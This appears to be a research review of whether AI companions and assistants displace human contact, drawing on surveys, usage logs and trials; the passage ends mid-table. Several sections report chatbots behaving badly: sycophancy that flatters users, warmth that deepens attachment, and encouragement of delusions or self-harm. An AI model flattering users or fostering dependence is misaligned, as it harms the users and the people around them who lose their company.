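# What Millions of Pleasant AI Relationships Could Do to Society

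## What is the worry about pleasant AI relationships?

Many people now use chatbots for company as well as for practical tasks. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Some are companion products, such as Replika and Character.AI, where a user talks with a lasting character who plays a friend, a mentor or a lover. Others are assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which someone may open to draft an email to a colleague and then keep using to complain about that colleague. Many users like these conversations and feel better afterwards.

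If millions of people find a pleasant AI system to talk to, they may give less time to one another, and that could leave everyone worse off, including people who never use a chatbot. This worry is less familiar than the cases that end badly, such as the lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, which have received most of the public attention. An early version of the worry appears in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on competition between AI systems and people, which suggests that AI could seem like ideal company and that people might drift apart as a result. China has already forbidden AI companies to have "design goals of replacing social interaction", according to The Yale Review's *My AI Boyfriend*.

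Esme Gordon-Craig described a small example in *ChatGPT has already killed off the graduate job*, an opinion column in a British newspaper. She and her best friend used to spend supper discussing the friend's social troubles. The friend began to use ChatGPT for academic work, then for problems with other friends, then for comfort, and the supper talks stopped. By this account, the friend got the advice and sympathy she wanted, at any hour, from something that never asked to talk about itself, while Gordon-Craig lost those conversations and got nothing in return. Vox's *Help! My friend is replacing me with AI* (2026) has a similar story from Brittany Panzer, a TikTok creator who felt she had lost a friend to ChatGPT without any quarrel.

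Both accounts come from the person left out, and friendships lapse for many reasons. Still, they illustrate the puzzle, since a survey of satisfied users would include the friend but not Gordon-Craig.

### The terms

An AI companion, such as Replika, is an AI system that people use, or a company sells, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a chatbot that people use mostly for tasks but sometimes for company or support. The researcher Rose Guingrich made the same distinction on the radio programme Science Friday, where she said that companion chatbots exist for the relationship, while ChatGPT is a tool that people can also use as a companion.

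In practice, users cross that line without noticing. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks a chatbot for questions to put to a doctor and ends up talking about being afraid. The patient's friends may be asleep, or the patient may not want to burden them.

An AI relationship is a repeated, emotionally meaningful exchange between one person and any AI system, whatever the product is for. A student who has told ChatGPT about every quarrel since September probably has one, but someone who has complained to it once does not. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) names three features that make people see an exchange as a relationship: each side's behaviour affects how things turn out for the other, a substitute would not be the same, and past conversations shape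 later ones. On their view, whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant, because the user's perception is what changes the user's behaviour.

Displacement means that AI use replaces contact with people that would otherwise have happened. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Supplement means that AI use leaves contact with people unchanged or increases it, as when someone talks to a chatbot at times when nobody else is available. A forum user in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) worked odd hours, usually came home to "no one to talk to", and looked forward to making up adventures with a chatbot.

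Many cases are harder to sort. An interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told a chatbot things they would not tell friends and family, because people get tired of constant complaining. This counts as supplement if the interviewee would otherwise have kept quiet, and as displacement if they would have waited a few days and called a friend. The chat log would look the same in both cases, because the difference depends on what the interviewee would have done without the AI.

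Social capital is the networks, groups and trust that let people help each other and act together. Parents who know one another from the school gate can find a babysitter at short notice or start a petition about the road outside.

A spillover is an effect of one person's choice on people who did not make it, such as Gordon-Craig's empty evenings. Conversation inherently has spillovers because an hour's talk between two friends gives each an hour of company. When one withdraws, the other loses that hour too, unless they find someone else to talk to. Spillovers can also be good, as when a man rehearses an apology with a chatbot and his brother receives a better one.

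### The argument in five links

With these terms the worry becomes a chain of five claims.

1. Many people form AI relationships and keep them up (adoption). This fails if most people try a companion, get bored and leave, or if they go on using assistants almost entirely for work.
2. The relationships take time and attention away from other people (displacement). This fails if the hours come out of television or sleep, or out of evenings that the user would have spent alone anyway.
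3. People around the user lose something too (spillover). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, point out that other communication technologies carry messages between people, whereas an AI companion can occupy someone's social attention with no person at the other end. This link fails if the friend who gets no call rings somebody else, or is glad of a quiet night.
4. Enough of these losses wear down social capital. Zhang and colleagues draw here on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that taking part in social life sustains networks, reciprocity and trust. This fails if people give up only the kind of talk that a community can spare. Two friends can stop analysing their dates over supper and both still coach a football team.
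5. With weaker ties, people lose influence over their society. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe one route, in which less of the social influence on each person comes from other people and more of it from AI systems, some of which a single company or government could steer. This would feed what *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes as humanity's slow loss of influence over its economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. The link fails if elections, courts and parties go on answering to citizens whose private lives have become more solitary.

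Each claim sounds plausible on its own, but the whole chain can still be unlikely. If each of the five links had, for illustration, a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance. The size of the effects also matters. For example, displacement could be real but amount to only four minutes a week.

However, the chain would matter even if it stopped partway. A town where neighbours no longer trust each other is a worse place to live, even if its residents keep all their political influence.

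### Harm to users and harm by way of satisfied users

Much of the research on AI companionship focuses on harm to individual users. Some users become dependent on a chatbot and feel cravings and distress when they cannot talk to it, some hold delusions that it encourages, and some harm themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is roughly a million people, based on the report's user numbers, and it is a serious problem regardless of any effect on society. But the five-link argument is mainly about the other 99.85 percent of users.

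Harm to users and harm to society can occur separately. A badly designed product might drive a few hundred people into delusion without affecting community life. A well-designed one might please every user and still leave everyone else with less company, because users choosing how to spend an evening have no reason to consider the friends they might otherwise have seen. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, makes a related distinction between disempowerment of one user in one situation and lasting, structural disempowerment.

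The remedies differ too, because a filter that catches talk of suicide will find nothing in a cheerful conversation about dating. Shi and colleagues object that California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires disclosure and protections against acute harm within a conversation but does not address a slow change in whom people turn to. Company training methods have a similar gap. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) observe that developers steer their models largely by ratings of individual replies, which record what pleases a user now. Such ratings can miss harm to the user that emerges over a year. They also omit the effect on the friend, who was not part of the conversation and could not rate it.

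Better design does not obviously solve the problem either. Knox and colleagues raise the possibility that AI companions will one day offer healthier relationships than people can. Users would then be better off by any ordinary measure of well-being, and might decide that other people are not worth the effort. Someone who cares only about users' well-being would have little reason to object. An objection has to rest on other people's losses, or on the view that human relationships are valuable in themselves.

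### The rival view

There is an equally direct argument that AI company is good for human relationships. It starts from the same premise, that many people will form AI relationships, but contradicts nearly every later step in the argument for worry.

For people who have nobody to call, the alternative to a chatbot is often no conversation at all, and relief from loneliness is a benefit in itself. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) explains that companions help chiefly by making people feel heard, which a busy or distracted friend does not always manage. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, has said that companions can make people happier, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Kuyda has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is right, the benefit could extend beyond the user, since happier people are usually easier to live with and more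 inclined to go out.

AI can also serve as practice. In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan said she had seen people with social anxiety finally ask someone on a date because Gemini, Google's chatbot, helped them write the message. She had also seen people pause during an argument to ask a chatbot how their partner might be feeling. A user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) wrote about practising better communication skills with chatbots. If such skills carry over, the next person who argues with that user benefits, even if they have never used a chatbot.

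AI can also free up time and patience. Someone who has already complained to a chatbot about work may have something better to talk about at supper, and a carer who lets AI do some of the listening may have more time and patience for the rest of the family. Some products bring people together directly. Knox and colleagues mention ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people make video calls to relatives, and Pengu, an app in which two people raise a virtual pet together. On this view, spillovers are mostly good, and social capital grows as people who had dropped out of social life return to it.

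This chain can also break if rehearsal doesn't lead to the real conversation, or if the freed hour goes to more chatbot use instead of to people. MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* raises the possibility that the better AI gets at relieving loneliness, the more it may displace ordinary friendship. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it is also one of the things that makes people go out and see others. Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion* makes the good outcome conditional on combining AI company with adequate human contact.

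The disagreement is largely about cause and effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, lists seven lines of argument, from six speakers, that AI companions relieve loneliness and isolation. It also lists five, from five speakers, that companions substitute for human partners. The two camps could share every value and still disagree about what people do after they close the app, which is a question evidence can help answer.

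### What kinds of evidence bear on each link

Adoption is the easiest to study. Researchers can use representative surveys to ask people whether they have AI relationships, though the answers depend heavily on the wording. Company records show what people typed, but they cover one product at a time, and it is easier to count messages in them than to measure emotional attachment.

The strongest tool for studying displacement is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign some people by chance to use a chatbot and compare them with people who do not. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is one such trial, and it tests whether companions help or harm social health. Chance assignment deals with the problem that lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots. But participants take up a habit they did not choose, usually for only a few weeks. Long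 surveys can follow people who already chose to use chatbots, and for longer. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. However, they asked about time spent with people in person only in the second survey, so the design cannot show whether that time had fallen.

To study spillover, researchers need data on people who are not users. They would have to question users' friends and partners, or compare whole groups, such as schools, in which different shares of people have AI relationships. Interviews can help them decide what to look for. Accounts in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) describe how private talk with a chatbot leaves other people fewer chances to offer their own view of a situation or to stay involved.

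Researchers track social capital through group membership, volunteering, time-use diaries and questions about trust. These measures change slowly and for many reasons, including a decline in civic life that may have begun long before chatbots. Studies of older technologies offer some help because they can use natural experiments, in which events expose some people to a change and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For instance, when television or broadband reached one town years before the next, researchers could compare the two. It is open to dispute how far the findings apply to a technology that converses with its users.

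The link to influence has the least evidence, mostly theory and historical analogy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers whether losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they trigger wider effects on society. It calls the possibility "highly speculative" and notes a lack of empirical methods to detect or measure such effects. Shi and colleagues want regulators to require the major AI platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use accompanies population-level declines in human contact. These audits would provide evidence about displacement and perhaps spillover, but they would not test the link to influence.

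## How many people have AI relationships, and how much time do they take?

About one American adult in ten sometimes turns to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and about one in 25 does so for companionship, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. That is about 27 million and 11 million people, respectively, out of roughly 267 million adults. In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media use, found that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, a much higher figure that has been in the news since. The results differ mainly because the survey questions covered different things.

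### What the surveys asked

Pew found that about half of adults use a chatbot and 24 percent use one every day, most often to look things up or for work. It then asked users, yes or no, whether they used chatbots for each of several purposes, including emotional support. Among adults under 30, 20 percent said yes to emotional support. That could include someone who went to ChatGPT for comfort once after a break-up as well as someone who talks to it every night.

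Teenagers gave similar answers when Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Of those surveyed, 64 percent used chatbots, but only 16 percent had used them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) asked about a type of product instead. Its 1,060 respondents, also aged 13 to 17, read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters" that they could text or talk with at any time. The examples were Character.AI and Replika, but ChatGPT and Claude counted too if a teenager used them as companions. The 72 percent includes anyone who had tried one for any reason, such as role-playing with a character from a favourite show. Fifty-two percent used companions at least a few times a month, and 13 percent used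 them daily, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a post from the California School Boards Association.

Common Sense Media's next survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered what children did with any AI product. In March 2026, 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 responded. Among those who used AI, 37 percent had at some point discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, including 8 percent who did so weekly and 5 percent who did so daily. About 11 percent of all the children surveyed did so at least once a week. These conversations are probably the closest match in these surveys to an AI relationship, since they are both repeated and emotional.

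| Survey | Activity | Ever | Regularly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, adults | Any chatbot use | 49% | 34% (several times a week or more) | 24% |
| | Emotional support or advice | 10% | – | – |
| | Companionship | 4% | – | – |
| McClain and colleagues, ages 13–17 | Any chatbot use | 64% | – | about 30% |
| | Emotional support or advice | 12% | – | – |
| Common Sense Media 2025, ages 13–17 | Using AI companions, including ChatGPT as one | 72% | 52% (a few times a month or more) | 13% |
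| Common Sense Media 2026, ages 9–17 | Discussing feelings or problems with AI | 32% | 11% (weekly or more) | 4% |

Even Michael Robb, the head of research at Common Sense Media, wondered whether some teenagers counted in the 72 percent had confused AI companions with ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, although they had been given a definition (Education Week, 2025). News reports then overstated the finding. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72 percent of teenagers "use AI for companionship", when many of them may have opened Character.AI once out of curiosity.

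Which product someone uses is a poor guide to whether they have an AI relationship. When Zhang and colleagues asked people who had been using Character.AI for about a year to describe their chatbot in their own words, about 40 percent called it something like a tool or an assistant. A count of Character.AI accounts would therefore include many people who have no AI relationship and miss people who confide in ChatGPT.

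Survey results also depend on who takes part. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025, in which 53.6 percent said they used chatbots to help with stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Two months later, only 49 percent of Pew's respondents used chatbots for anything. Pew also found that only a fifth of users turned to one for emotional support. The George Mason wording is broader, since a request for a breathing exercise would count, but for both surveys to be right, practically every chatbot user in the country would have to use one for mental health. The George Mason sample probably had a larger share of keen chatbot users than the country does.

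Pew's panel had a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, counting refusals and dropouts since recruitment, and statistical weighting can only partly correct for that. The figures could also be too low because some people are too embarrassed to tell a pollster that they talk to a chatbot for company.

All these surveys cover the United States alone, and they are a weak basis for guessing the level anywhere else.

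### What people type

Emotional use looks rare in company records, which don't depend on users' memory or candour. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming of 1.58 million messages, drawn at random from more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of the messages, and games and role-play another 0.4 percent, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

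Anthropic, which makes Claude, got a similar result. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. Researchers removed those in which people were producing text, such as stories or blog posts, then used an AI model to find "affective" conversations among the rest. These are personal exchanges in which the user wants advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. They made up 2.9 percent of the total, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent. Low numbers are more likely for Claude because it is for adults only and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic role-play. The researchers also noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, even though the user had come for something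 else.

A year later Anthropic sampled a million more conversations, from March and April 2026, and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Around 6 percent were requests for personal guidance, and 12 percent of those concerned relationships, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. The 6 percent isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.9 percent, because the new category includes questions about health, money and whether to take a job, and covers only conversations in which the user asks what to do, which someone who only wants company may never do.

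A small share of messages can come from a large share of users, because most people use an assistant for many other things. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, collected the chat histories of 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection, but only about 20 percent of the same people said they had never used AI for social purposes. Someone who asks ChatGPT for thirty recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and then once for help with a lonely weekend, adds only one conversation to the first figure but still counts as a person who has used AI socially.

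At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 percent is about 48 million daily messages about relationships and personal reflection, or some 330 million a week. The published percentage doesn't show how many people send them. If those people send an average of ten a week each, there are 33 million of them, or about 5 percent of the 700 million weekly users in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If they average a hundred, there are 3.3 million.

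### The time budget

How much AI relationships displace other activities depends more on the time people spend on them than on how many people have them, because free time is limited. If 10 percent of adults talked to an AI for company for 30 minutes a day, the average across all adults would be 3 minutes a day.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) shows how much time Americans spend on activities that AI company would compete with. In 2025, about 6,100 people aged 15 and over described their previous day to interviewers, activity by activity. On average, they watched television for about 156 minutes a day, spent 37 minutes on games and leisure use of computers, which includes social media, and spent 35 minutes socialising and communicating. They also read for 16 minutes (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes*).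 Three minutes of AI company would therefore be about a fifth of the time they spent reading, a twelfth of the time they spent socialising and a fiftieth of the time they spent watching television.

The 35 minutes understate human contact. The Bureau records only the main activity at each moment, so an hour's talk over dinner usually goes down as eating. The same rule would hide much AI conversation, such as messages to a chatbot during a television programme, and the published categories have no line for AI at all. (A government shutdown also left a six-week gap in the 2025 interviews, though the Bureau has historically found little seasonal variation.)

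An average of three minutes a day is probably too high for today. Pew's 10 percent is the share of adults who ever use chatbots for emotional support, and few of them are likely to do so for half an hour every day. ChatGPT users each sent about 25 messages a week, and on average barely more than half a message concerned relationships, personal reflection or role-play. If writing each message and reading the reply takes a minute, that is about five seconds a day. Companion products add to this, but only 3 percent of American adults use Character.AI at all. Even if a third of them spent an hour a day on it, the national average would rise by 36 seconds. These are rough sums, and the ChatGPT data are from 2025, but an average below one minute a day seems more likely than three.

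The table shows what it would take for AI company to match older habits.

| Share of adults who use AI for company each day | Minutes each | Average per head | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | A fifth of reading |
| 25% | 60 | 15 | Reading |
| 40% | 90 | 36 | Socialising |
| 80% | 195 | 156 | Television |

An average of 3 minutes would have to grow nearly twelvefold to match socialising and 52-fold to match television. If it doubled every year, it would match socialising in about three and a half years and television in just under six. If the average started at one minute, each would take about a year and a half longer.

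Steady doubling is a strong assumption, though. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 23 percent in early 2024 to 34 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in 2026, which is fast but well short of doubling each year. It also can't keep doubling without passing 100 percent, and about two thirds of adults who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within twelve months. For AI company to take up nearly as much time as television, most adults would need to spend long sessions with it every day, and the surveys show nothing like that yet.

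If the average of 3 minutes a day spent on AI relationships all came out of socialising, people would lose about 9 percent of their socialising time. That would equal half the decline between 2015 and 2025, when average socialising fell from 41 minutes a day to 35. But if the 3 minutes came out of all leisure in proportion, socialising would lose only about 20 seconds a day, because it makes up just a ninth of leisure time. The effect on socialising depends much more on which activities people cut back than on whether the average is 2 minutes or 4.

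When Pew asked chatbot users how chatbots affected their relationships with other people, 72 percent said they neither helped nor hurt, 13 percent said they helped and 15 percent said they hurt. These answers are consistent with a small average effect, but they are weak evidence that chatbots don't displace time with people. Few users would notice a change of a minute or two a day, and Pew did not survey their friends, who might have noticed one.

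### Heavy users

A few people probably account for most of the time spent in AI relationships. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey allows a rough estimate for children. The estimate assumes that children who discuss their feelings with AI daily do so 30 days a month, the weekly group 8 days, the monthly group 2, and the rest once every two months. The daily group is about one in seven of the children who ever do this, but on these assumptions it accounts for roughly 60 percent of their combined days of use. If daily users also talk for longer each time, their share of the minutes is likely to be higher.

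Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that no type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in a random sample drawn over two weeks. Such a sample may include only one or two conversations from a person who had fifty. As the appendix acknowledges, the low average shows that a handful of people did not dominate the sample, but heavy users may still exist.

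The effects of an average of 3 minutes a day per adult would depend on how that time was distributed. If 10 percent of adults each spent half an hour a day with an AI, many friendships might lose an occasional phone call. If 2 percent each spent two and a half hours, a small number of people could drop out of their friends' lives almost entirely while everyone else carried on as before.

It also matters who the heavy users are. In the 2026 survey, 56 percent of children said they would first talk to a trusted adult about their feelings or a personal problem, 32 percent to a friend and 5 percent to a chatbot. The share choosing a chatbot was 14 percent among children who often felt lonely and 3 percent among those who hardly ever did. If lonely people are also the heaviest users, many of their hours with AI may replace time alone, but any human contact they did lose would be a much larger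 share of what they have.

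## What do experiments show about AI use and human contact?

Randomised trials provide some evidence that AI use displaces human contact, but the measured effects are small and several trials found none. The two most direct tests both support displacement: regular ChatGPT users met people more often when they gave up AI for two weeks, and French adults ate more dinners alone when they had a personal conversation with a chatbot every day for four weeks. Chatbots relieve loneliness straight after a conversation, but most trials that lasted weeks found no lasting improvement.

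### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, 306 participants were randomly assigned to stop for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. A fall of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also met people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). Mood, general well-being and working hours did not change detectably.

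The result for time spent socialising is less clear. The paper's abstract lists it among the increases, but in the participants' daily reports the average increase was not statistically significant, so chance alone might explain it. The gap between the groups did widen over the fortnight.

About 84 percent of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so most were not giving up a companion. Some said afterwards that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. But only about 8 percent of the fourteen-day group's answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, and 42 percent described little or no change in their social lives. Others attributed the improvement to spending less time on their devices, which could also result from giving up a phone game.

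If contact really does fall in this way, a count of AI relationships leaves out much of the displacement. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to stop a tap dripping has no AI relationship, but she may have missed a chat with the neighbour who owns a wrench. The group to watch would then be the quarter of American adults who use a chatbot every day, instead of the tenth who ever use one for emotional support. (The neighbour misses the chat too, which the trial could not detect because it surveyed only users.)

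There are reasons for caution. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect on loneliness was a third of that. If hours with AI replace hours with people, heavy daily users would be expected to benefit more than light ones, but they did not. People with older accounts did benefit more.

At the follow-up two weeks after the break ended, the loneliness gap had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, even though the ChatGPT records that participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. People may have kept up contacts they had renewed during the break, or the 442 who answered the follow-up may have differed from the 183 who did not.

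### Flattering and friendly chatbots

Other researchers varied how the chatbot behaved. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. In their main trial, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic toward some users, was neutral toward others, and challenged the views of the rest.

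After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral chatbot, and this difference statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. Presumably their friends listened as well as before but compared poorly with a chatbot that agreed with everything.

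In the first of four shorter studies, 228 people said they wanted understanding and recognition much more from those close to them than from AI. In the second, 391 people talked a problem over with a chatbot, and the sycophantic version gave them more understanding and recognition than the neutral one did. In the third, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, but discussed the problem with a chatbot first. After the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and they were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. In the fourth, 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, and 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

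People who feel they have talked enough about a problem no longer have a reason to bring it to a friend, so conversations like Gordon-Craig's suppers could plausibly end this way. But those 592 people were only predicting a conversation, and the three-week trial found no drop in time with others. Dissatisfaction might take longer than three weeks to reduce visits, or it might never reduce them.

The satisfaction result compares two kinds of chatbot, so it measures the effect of flattery rather than of AI use in general. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, which makes it a weaker test than a main hypothesis. Their chatbots also forgot everything between sessions, unlike many commercial products.

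Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied warmth in a similar way. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing an interest in the person. They set the chatbot's friendliness by adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

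The friendly versions did not detectably change social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, compared with the unfriendly versions. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the friendly chatbots (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any harm from the friendliness was probably very small.

However, the friendly versions made people more attached. Their users were sadder when conversations ended and wanted AI companionship in future more, by about 6 points out of 100 on each measure. People also found the friendly chatbots more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23 percent of all participants followed that pattern, with roughly one additional case for every 23 people who got a friendly chatbot instead of an unfriendly one.

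Users became most attached to a moderately friendly chatbot and found it the most appealing, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of friendliness. This suggests that demand for AI companionship could grow without users gaining much from it. It doesn't show that they would spend less time with other people.

### A daily chat for several weeks

In the largest trial, which was French, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The daily talkers rated the conversations as pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov,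 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the daily talkers also spent less time in person with friends and family.

This is close to what the argument for worry predicts, with people enjoying the chats and seeing less of each other. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a chatbot might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving someone "slightly less inclined to go out". The trial did not directly test his guess.

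With so many participants, even a small effect can be statistically clear. The researchers calculated in the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), that even 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Participants reported for themselves how many days they complied, and the researchers never saw the conversations. The comparison group could keep using AI, so the trial compares more personal AI talk with less, rather than with none.

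A much smaller trial found no such harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano had 183 people spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by the end. Replika may have increased people's desire for company, or it may have left them unsatisfied.

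Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

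People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the experiment and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. The researchers randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and what about, but participants chose how long to continue beyond the minimum, so the result does not prove that ChatGPT displaced human contact. Someone whose friends were away that month, for example, may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but because everyone used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues could not rule out the season or the holidays as the cause.

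Differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. For the same amount of time spent, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, and people who used either of the AI's voices ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. The advantage of voice faded among heavier users.

In one longer trial, which lasted six weeks, college students who received an AI companion designed for wellness became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. De Freitas, a co-author of the trial, cites it in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is the best trial evidence for the rival view that AI helps people back into social life. But it doesn't show that the students saw more of one another, and because the comparison group received nothing, the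 benefits might have come from getting any kind of help rather than from the AI.

### Chatbots against people, videos and silence

The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes mostly from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, in which De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately before and after 15-minute sessions. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale whether people talked to a chatbot or to another person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and sitting alone with nothing to do raised loneliness by 5 points.

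The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of a confusingly worded comprehension question, but the results held when they included them. The human partners were strangers from the same paid-survey site, so the finding that a chatbot matches a person applies to 15 minutes with a stranger and is little evidence about time with an old friend.

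The same team then had people chat for 15 minutes a day for a week. Loneliness fell by about 6 points per session on average, and after the chats it was lower than in a comparison group that only filled in a short survey. But over the week, loneliness fell at least as fast in the comparison group, so the daily relief did not seem to accumulate. De Freitas's own later review describes the benefit as temporary.

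*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) followed 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted another first-year student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Chatting with Sam did no more for loneliness than journaling, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

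Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond with care when they were texting a person, and Li suspects that a chatbot can't provide the experience of giving support. When the study ended, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the habit.

De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. He led the more favourable trials and so has a stake in this, but both points are fair, and a short meeting could make two weeks of texting feel quite different. Li's senior colleague, Elizabeth Dunn, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that AI might do more for isolated older adults.

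There is little evidence on this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 people in total and finds no significant reduction in loneliness. Some of the trials may have used robots. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.57 standard deviations to a rise of 1.23, so the result is compatible with anything from a very large reduction in loneliness to a large increase.

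### Why the results differ

The table lists the main trials. A dash means that the trial has no result of that kind to compare.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Loneliness | Human contact and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Long or one-day break from AI, 625 regular users | 14 days | Lower after the long break | More meetings in person after the long break |
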